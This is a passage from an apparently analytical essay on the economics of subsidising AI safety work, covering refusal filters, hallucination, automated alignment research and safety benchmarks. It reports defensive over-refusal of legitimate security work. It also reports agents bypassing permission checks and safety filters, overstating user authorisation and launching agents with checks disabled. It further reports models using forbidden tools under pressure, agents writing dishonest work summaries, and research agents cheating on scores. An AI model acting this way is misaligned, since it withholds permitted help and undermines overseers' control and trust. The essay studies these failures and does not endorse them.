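Over-refusal hurts sales most when the people refused would pay for the dangerous-sounding work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an authorised competition in defending computer networks. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained words associated with attacks. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusal more likely, and models refused the most critical defensive tasks at the highest rates.

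Security professionals had similar complaints about Fable 5. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said that it rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that just asking for secure code could trigger the switch to the weaker model, as Сизов reports.

Such refusals can harm the public too. If a hospital's security team can't get help repairing a flaw, patients bear some of the risk, so an imprecise filter reduces *e* as well as *v*. Work that makes refusals more precise helps with both, but the seller has plenty of reason to fund it. For example, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models on harmless prompts with one score for helpfulness and another that discourages refusals. This kind of work would probably qualify for a refusal research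 credit, and the developer would get fewer complaints from customers.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made a different trade-off with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model on their own computers. It can't impose its filters on those copies or recall them, so it tried to make the model itself less able to hack. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without these cuts.

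Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on the same test Moonshot's previous model scored 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another model with open weights, scored 85.7%. Moonshot's customers, and any attackers among them, therefore still received a far better hacking tool than before, but attackers could already get a slightly better one from DeepSeek. The public benefited because Moonshot didn't raise the best open-weights score from 85.7% to 90.5%, which fits the company's stated aim of not advancing the frontier of cyber capability with open weights.

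The commercial cost was probably modest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Customers still got a good coding model, though it was less useful to security firms. Moonshot may also have had a legal reason for caution. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

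For the subsidy test, *v* has to include the sales a safeguard loses, so it can be negative. Suppose a filter costs $2 million to build and loses $5 million of business from security professionals, with no commercial benefit. Even if the government pays the $2 million, the developer is $5 million worse off. A research credit covers only part of the engineering cost, so it can't make a filter like this profitable. The government would need to require the filter or compensate the developer for the lost sales.

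### What refusals earn

Refusals also bring in revenue. A business that offers the public a chatbot has to catch whatever the model lets through, and Al Hasan and Biswas note that permissive models need stronger moderation by whoever deploys them. A developer that has already done this work can charge for it, though economic models differ on how much business customers will pay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks reputation can have a similar effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies almost always became more interested in those practices, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission,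 so not every safeguard pays for itself.

Legal liability raises the private return on refusal training when victims can trace the harm to a model's answer. A patient with a saved conversation is much more likely to be able to do this than victims of a cyberattack who don't know which tools the attacker used. Liability is therefore likely to strengthen the incentive for refusals that protect customers more than for those that protect strangers.

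Permission to sell can be worth more than any of this. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban. They argued that it left defenders without the model while China's Zhipu AI filled the gap with GLM-5.2. An updated Fable 5 was back by early July. *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (Antipov, 2026) describes programmers' disappointment that it blocked requests that posed no real threat. If the stricter safeguards helped Anthropic get the model back on the market, they were worth annoying some customers.

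### When a safeguard becomes a condition of sale

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to go further and require testing of advanced models for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If a model had to pass such tests before release, the return on a filter would include the profit from the whole product.

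A filter against biological misuse might cost $10 million, return $3 million through the developer's reputation and spare outsiders $20 million of harm. Without a rule, the developer needs a 70% credit to build it, as with the earlier $3 million project. If the developer may not sell a model without the filter, and expects the model to earn $100 million, the filter is worth $103 million to the developer, which will build it without any credit. A 25% credit would then give the developer $2.5 million for a filter it would have built anyway. This depends on enforcement, since a rule that developers expect to evade adds little to *v*.

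A company can impose such a condition on itself. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company separately postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

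The release pause makes better filters very valuable to Anthropic. If a new model would earn $50 million a week (an invented figure), an improvement that lets Anthropic release it two weeks sooner is worth $100 million. No plausible research credit would add much to that incentive. A credit also wouldn't make it easier to hold a model back, because waiting costs Anthropic revenue, and the credit would only offset research spending.

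*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If a tax credit for safety spending had started that month, Anthropic's safety spending would have jumped while its spending on model building fell. An auditor might well have suspected Anthropic of relabeling model building as safety work, although the staff really had changed jobs. The credit would still have been a windfall, because Anthropic made the change without it.

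Investors didn't seem to mind the delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The essay also contained proposals for regulation and other news, so the rise doesn't show how much investors valued the filters. A voluntary condition is also less secure than a legal one, because the company decides when its filters are good enough and can lower the standard if competitors pull ahead.

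The same refusal can therefore pass or fail the subsidy test depending on the rules around it:

| What the safeguard blocks | Who would bear most of the harm | Return to the developer | What a credit would mostly buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse and unqualified advice | Users and business customers | Usually above cost | Windfall |
| Help for competing developers | The developer | Usually above cost | Windfall, or relabeling if the public gains nothing |
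| Hate speech, private data, sexual images of real people | Often outsiders | High for cases likely to become public | Mostly windfall, with some extra protection |
| Help with biological or cyber attacks, where sale is unconditional | Outsiders | Low, sometimes negative | Extra protection if the rate is high enough, but nothing if lost sales exceed the gains |
| Help with biological or cyber attacks, where sale depends on the safeguard | Outsiders | Far above cost, up to the required standard | Windfall up to that standard |

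A subsidy could still help with protection beyond the required standard. Suppose the $10 million filter satisfies the regulator, and a better one would cost another $5 million, earn the developer another $1 million and prevent another $15 million of harm to outsiders. With a 25% credit, the developer would still pay $3.75 million of the extra cost for a return of $1 million, so the developer would stop at the legal minimum. The government would have to cover 80% of the extra cost, or $4 million, for the developer to break even. An 80% credit on the whole $15 million filter would cost the government $12 million for the same improvement.

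Subsidising only the extra work requires a clear standard to measure it against, and regulators would have to keep raising that standard as attackers gain access to better models. Research that produces more accurate filters would help regulators raise it, especially if the developer publishes the research and competitors can use it. The first developer to pay for such research gets only part of that benefit. It may also prefer to keep a good filter to itself if having one lets it release a model while its competitors wait.

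## Reliability work: fewer false answers, and the rare failures buyers do not pay for

Refusal training can reduce a developer's sales, but reliability work mostly gives customers more of what they want. Much of it aims to reduce hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Some of it improves calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it puts its confidence at 70%. Reliability also matters for agents, models that run programs or send messages on a user's behalf. A reliable agent does the same job correctly each time, stays within its permissions, and honestly reports what it did.

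For years developers sold models that presented guesses as facts, although hardly any customer wants such a model. Competition did not prevent this, even though reliability work sounds like ordinary quality control, which competition ought to take care of.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

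They trace the problem to pretraining. A model that produced only valid answers could also tell valid answers from invalid ones, so producing only valid answers must be hard wherever telling them apart is hard. They prove that the rate of false answers is at least roughly twice the error rate in telling them apart. Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

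Later training could still teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think developers have made slow progress on this because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing gives a better score however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked worked this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts.

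They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, an error costs three points.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly without guessing, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 30% chance of being right. The cautious model answers "I don't know" to those 40, while the bluffing model guesses and gets 12 right.

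| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Bluffing | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |

Most customers would rather have the cautious model, but the bluffing one looks better in a launch announcement. A developer can therefore neglect something buyers want if it doesn't raise the scores that sell models. In the subsidy test, *v* is low because buyers can't see the improvement, though they would value it. A tax credit would make the improvement cheaper to develop, but the developer would still lose 12 points on the benchmark. Changing the benchmark's marking scheme would remove that loss and cost very little.

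The argument is persuasive about incentives but less conclusive about causes, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under both marking schemes and compare them. They do reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Test scores might explain the decline, but so might human raters who like confident answers.

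### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now runs a test that does penalise bluffing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one, so a model with equal numbers of each scores zero. Declining to answer carries no penalty. When the test came out, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

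By late 2026 the top score was 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon, on a version of the test without the questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of only 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. With no penalty for errors, Fable would beat Gemini by 68 to 59. With a three-point penalty, the same answers would give Fable 2 points and Gemini about 45. (Fable might decline more questions if its instructions mentioned the penalty.)

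The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers are false. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, and its accuracy was four points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Not every new model improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

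Models make fewer mistakes when they can look things up. In 2025 OpenAI tested models on real ChatGPT requests with web browsing switched on. It found major false claims in 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's thinking model, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. GPT-5 made nearly as many correct claims per answer, so the improvement didn't come from making far fewer claims.

For agents, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test in which Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Agents still have trouble finishing the work. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 69%, on a test of business workflows that gives credit only for objectives completed without breaking the rules. Some of these gains may come from more capable models rather than safety work, but buyers benefit either way.

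### What buyers pay for

The evidence that business buyers pay for reliability is mostly indirect. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as it now does for its predecessor, which more often gave confident but unfounded answers. But Astra is also better at many other things, and a list price doesn't show how much customers bought.

The tests that buyers and their suppliers choose are more revealing. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, helped revise a test of legal work so that a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis runs that test alongside others on banking support and office workflows. When the company revised its main ranking, it dropped several exam-style tests and added AA-Omniscience. These changes had already partly weakened Kalai's complaint about scoring, and no one needed a research subsidy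 to make them.

But this demand covers only failures that buyers notice. Suppose a developer sells an agent that processes 10 million invoices a year, and each mistake costs the customer $20 to find and correct. A $3 million project would cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. Customers would save $8 million from having 400,000 fewer mistakes. If the developer can collect half of that through higher prices, *v* is $4 million, and it will do the project without a subsidy.

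Suppose that once in a million invoices the agent gets around a broken permission check and exposes strangers' bank details. This happens ten times a year and costs those strangers $2 million each time. Another $3 million project would prevent nine of the ten incidents and spare strangers $18 million of harm. The customer loses only $20,000 per incident, so it would save $180,000, and the developer might collect $90,000 of that. The government would have to pay 97% of the project's cost for the developer to break even. If victims could sue and the developer expected to pay for a tenth of the harm, *v* would rise to $1.89 million and the necessary credit would fall to 37%, so a 25% credit would still be too small.

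Buyers would struggle to reward the second project even if they cared about strangers, because they could not easily tell whether it had worked. In a trial of 500 invoices, an agent with a 5% error rate makes about 25 mistakes and one with a 1% rate makes about five, so a buyer can easily see the difference. But a trial of 100,000 invoices would miss the one-in-a-million failure about 90% of the time. A buyer would need to run about three million invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

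The permission check in this example resembles something Anthropic found when monitoring Mythos 5.1 internally. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In still rarer cases it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, though a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 cases in a billion outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions. This is reassuring about the model's aims, but customers whose tasks get done have little reason to complain, so market pressure may not be enough to fix these failures.

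Fixing common errors could increase the harm from rare ones. A company that finds mistakes in one in twenty of the invoices its agent handles will probably keep someone checking them all. If the rate falls to one in a hundred, the company may give the agent more work and stop checking most of it. Some improvements help with both kinds of error, though. An agent that reports honestly when it has bypassed a check gives its user a chance to limit the damage, whether the failure is common or rare.

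### When AI agents do the repairs

Developers may soon need very little money to fix the failures they can measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and other faults in language models with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) went further, using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to tackle ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty.

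For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests and shared the result with the other agents. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

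The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed. If a method raises a model from 40% to 85% on a test, it closes 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75% of the gap. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

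Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers attempted. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a person. The comparison favoured the agents, though, because each person submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The team also found and excluded 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score.

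In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet was aiming directly for a high score on that audit, so the comparison doesn't mean that it had replaced the rest of the training.

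At $4 an hour, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding processors, and their software is free for others to use. A 25% credit on the $960 would be $240, which is unlikely to change any developer's plans. Cheap repairs therefore weaken the case for subsidising work on well-measured problems. If a developer still doesn't fix such a failure, the likely reason is that the fix makes the product worse in some way or that nobody is asking for it, and a credit for research costs would not solve either problem.

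This evidence has limits. Most of the experiments used models much smaller than the ones developers sell, and the team didn't check whether the improvements persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Good scores on public tests are also only a rough guide to how a model behaves in use.

More importantly, the agents need a score to work towards, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are too new or too rare. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix would take far longer than half an hour. The team suggests research on estimating very small risks, predicting which failures the next generation of models will have, and turning a few recorded incidents into a realistic test.

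A subsidy would do more good paying for tests than for repairs, because every developer can use a good test on its agents once it is public. Private companies do build some tests. Artificial Analysis, for example, has released part of its question set, but that set covers the kind of error that customers already ask about.

### The case for public money

Kraprayoon (2025) starts from a similar division in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that hurt their own business, such as chatbots giving bad customer service or self-driving cars crashing, because customers demand it and companies worry about being liable. Kraprayoon wants the government to pay for research that neither customer demand nor liability pushes companies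 to do.

Some of this is basic research into why models develop abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted, which is expensive and earns little in the short term. Some would protect AI systems against attacks by foreign governments, and this work may take years and require companies to coordinate. The rest concerns what happens when many agents interact. They could spread one failure through a whole system or coordinate where people can't see them, and it may be unclear afterwards whose agent was responsible. In the invoice example, that uncertainty would remove the liability that raised *v* from $90,000 to $1.89 million.

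Kraprayoon proposes a government-led consortium, prizes and small, fast grants rather than a tax credit. Two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, would lead the consortium of companies and universities. A fellowship for young researchers, including money for them to give out as grants, would cost about $40 million a year. Agencies could begin by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to this work.

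Grants are better than a credit for research with a very low *v*, such as RLHF in 2017. Officials will often choose badly, but that is tolerable if the grants are small and a few succeed. Kraprayoon cites an earlier fast-grant programme in which more than 10% of projects had links to transformative results.

The proposal is less convincing where it has to win over the companies. Researchers need access to the developers' best models, so Kraprayoon proposes that government-funded researchers work on the companies' own deployment problems in return, with the companies keeping full rights to sell the results. The memo argues that companies need security solutions to win regulated industries and business customers. If so, they already have a reason to pay for some of this research, and they would again receive a windfall, this time as free staff.

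The memo's opening argument has the same weakness. It cites hallucinations and the finding that only 32% of Americans trust AI, but a developer that solved either problem would sell more. Developers also have some commercial reason to invest in security, since they lose a great deal if someone steals their model, though probably less than the public would if the thief were a hostile government. The case for public money is strongest for failures that arise when different companies' agents interact. No developer can fix those alone, and a customer who paid extra for a safer agent would still be exposed to everyone else's.

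## Can tests separate safety progress from general capability?

A government can't observe what a safety project is worth to its developer, so officials who want to avoid paying for ordinary product work need to measure something else. One option is to measure capability, meaning what a model can do, whether or not doing it is safe. If scores on a safety test rise whenever models become more capable, developers will raise those scores anyway as they build better products. A subsidy could exclude work to raise those scores and pay only for work on problems that more capable models still have.

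Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a method for finding these problems. They wanted to define AI safety research as a set of goals measurably separable from general capability gains. They wrote for researchers and didn't propose a tax rule, but a tax rule that tried to exclude capability work would need something like their method.

### Ranking the same models twice

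The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They rescaled each test so that the average score was zero and the standard deviation was one. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out as much as possible. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores, then

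capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where the squares of the weights add up to one. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the test results.

Next they ranked the same models on a safety test, with the safest first, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

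Here is an invented example with five models and two ability tests. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, each gets the same weight, about 0.71.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | −1.7 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | −1.2 | 45 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.0 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 0.9 | 60 | 50 |
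| E | 80 | 75 | 2.1 | 70 | 30 |

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For the jailbreak test, Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is −30%. If a rule accepted only tests with a correlation below 40%, a developer could claim the subsidy for its jailbreak research but not for its truthfulness research.

### The 2024 results

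Around half of the real safety tests turned out to track capability closely. These are some of the results, all arranged so that a higher score means a safer model:

| What the test rewards | Test | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
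| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81% to −88% |

The models are now far behind the best ones, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The MT-Bench result fits the commercial history of RLHF. The weapons result is almost inevitable, because the test counts lacking knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking as safe, and more capable models contain more knowledge of every subject.

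For calibration, the answer depended on the scoring formula. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. Across the chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Calibration error, which compares a model's confidence only with how often it is right at that level of confidence, had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy. The two differ because the Brier score is a sum:

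Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Calibration error is the square root of the first term. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on calibration after training a bigger model that answers more questions correctly but is no better calibrated.

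### How capability work comes to be called safety work

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They think it has three sources. People tend to assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research, even if another group could have published much the same paper as capability research. Companies like to report rising safety scores because it makes them look responsible, especially when regulators are paying attention. And researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants.

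A tax credit would give every developer with a tax bill the same motive grant applicants have to relabel ordinary work as safety research. The relabeling would also be hard to catch, because a developer that booked part of an ordinary training run as truthfulness research could show the auditor a real improvement on TruthfulQA.

Warnings from a test's creators don't seem to stop developers from reporting general capability as safety progress. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers are clear from the text. Its creators added them for comparison with the ambiguous questions, which are the test's focus. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result. Two years later, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that developers releasing a commercial model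 often report accuracy on BBQ and no other measure of bias. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

### Newer models and more tests

Recent evidence supports the idea of a general capability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used capability tests and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores.

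Safety tests are much less uniform. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them safety tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same kind. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, had found only weak correlations with capability for the main bias tests they chose. A test's format was a better predictor than its subject of which other tests it would agree with. For example, a refusal test with multiple-choice questions ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did. A developer might therefore be able to move a test across the 40% line by rewriting the questions in another format.

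Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety tests. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between scores on two harm tests and a test that rewards answering harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found the same strong trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost none across their 21 models, but the two newer studies cover many more models and agree with each other. If they are right, a developer can raise its score on one safety test by accepting a lower score on another, and a credit based only on the first test would pay the developer for doing so.

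Researchers can design a safety test whose scores don't mainly reflect general capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for instance by having it write a misleading press statement. They count the model as lying if the two answers conflict. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 87.3%) but to be less honest (−59.9%). TruthfulQA, which many developers had treated as a measure of honesty, mostly measures how accurate a model's beliefs are.

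*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested restraint in a similar way. It gave an agent a task and two tools for completing it, and warned the agent not to use one of them because of the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or a threat to replace it. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. When asked directly, the models almost always acknowledged that the tool was off limits, so the failures didn't come from ignorance of the rules. The correlation between safety and the models' general quality was about 0.10 in size, but with just 12 models, the true relationship could be moderately strong in either direction.

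As of 2026, more capable models still aren't reliably safer. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave people in dangerous situations far more workable advice than Kimi K2.6 did, but that following its advice was hardly any safer.

### How stable is a correlation?

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four safety tests for agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model is itself the agent, and it scores well if it completes little of the harmful tasks it receives. Across 18 models, there was almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognising safe records and doing well on AgentHarm. Across the first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When the team drew random groups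 of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The correlation with capability also differed between the two samples of models. The share of safe records that a model recognised correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across nine models, and at 0.16 across 20. Under a 40% rule, the same research would have been ineligible with the smaller sample and eligible with the larger one. The choice of score mattered about as much. For the same 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 when Wang and colleagues used F1, R-Judge's headline score.

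F1 has a worse problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If a credit required an F1 score of 0.69, a developer could qualify with a useless monitor that labels every record unsafe.

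Small samples probably explain much of this instability, and a government could require a large one. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, and their main findings held in both groups. But what some tests measure does change as models improve. *The MASK Benchmark* notes that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more human misconceptions, and that still larger models reversed the trend. A developer that began a truthfulness project while the correlation was low could have lost its eligibility before finishing.

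### The effect of a project

Even a stable correlation across a group of finished models may not hold at all for the one project that a subsidy would fund.

Suppose all five developers in the earlier example adopt a technique that adds 15 points to their models' truthfulness scores. Every model now gives fewer false answers, but their order is the same, so the correlation is still 90% and the work still doesn't qualify. Now suppose only the developers of D and E, the two most capable models, build a filter that adds 40 points to their jailbreak scores. D's score is now 90 and E's is 70, which raises the correlation from −30% to 60%. Jailbreak research would lose its eligibility because of the two developers' success, even though no model has become more capable.

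Ren and colleagues would regard the second case as good news. They suggest that once a widely adopted technique ties a safety property to capability, researchers should move on. This makes some sense for a subsidy too, since work that all the leading developers do routinely needs no public money. But in the example, the developers of A, B and C still have no filter, and they would lose the credit.

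Developers also make very different choices at the same level of capability. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x22B got almost identical scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (33.3% and 33.2%), but Wang and colleagues gave them safety scores of 0.81 and 0.24 on AgentHarm. Some of that difference may come from models trying harmful tasks and failing, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe. Rewarding developers whose models score higher on safety than others of equal capability could therefore partly reward failure at the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models tested, got the highest safety score.

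Testing one model with and without a project is a fairer way to judge it. OpenAI compared safe completions with refusal training this way, and Anthropic's automated researchers were tested similarly. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such comparisons, because earlier norms of this kind were weak and people drifted back to scores that rise with capability. A tax authority could enforce the comparisons better than a norm does, because it can refuse to pay. They would be expensive for a frontier model, since the developer might have to repeat part of the training for an auditor. If a comparison showed that the project made the model safer, that would be good evidence against relabeling, but the developer might have paid for the project without a subsidy.

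### Separate from capability, but not from profit

Customers pay for many things besides capability, and the clearest example is fewer needless refusals. Desai and colleagues checked whether OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, was actually measuring reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, and found that it had much more in common with other over-refusal tests. Research that improves the OR-Bench score would therefore have a good chance of passing a capability rule, even though customers would pay for the improvement.

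Buyers may also pay for resistance to misuse. Jailbreak tests had low correlations with capability in 2024, but a bank still doesn't want strangers tricking its chatbot into abusing customers. Sycophancy tests had a strongly negative correlation with capability, yet OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update without a subsidy. The correlation doesn't directly measure *v*, the developer's private return in the subsidy test.

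Publishing a safety score can even raise *v*. Wang and colleagues start from the possibility that a company building an agent will choose between models by a single safety score, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that safety results drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing. If a government named certain tests in a tax rule, those tests would become more prominent, and the work would then pay for itself for some developers.

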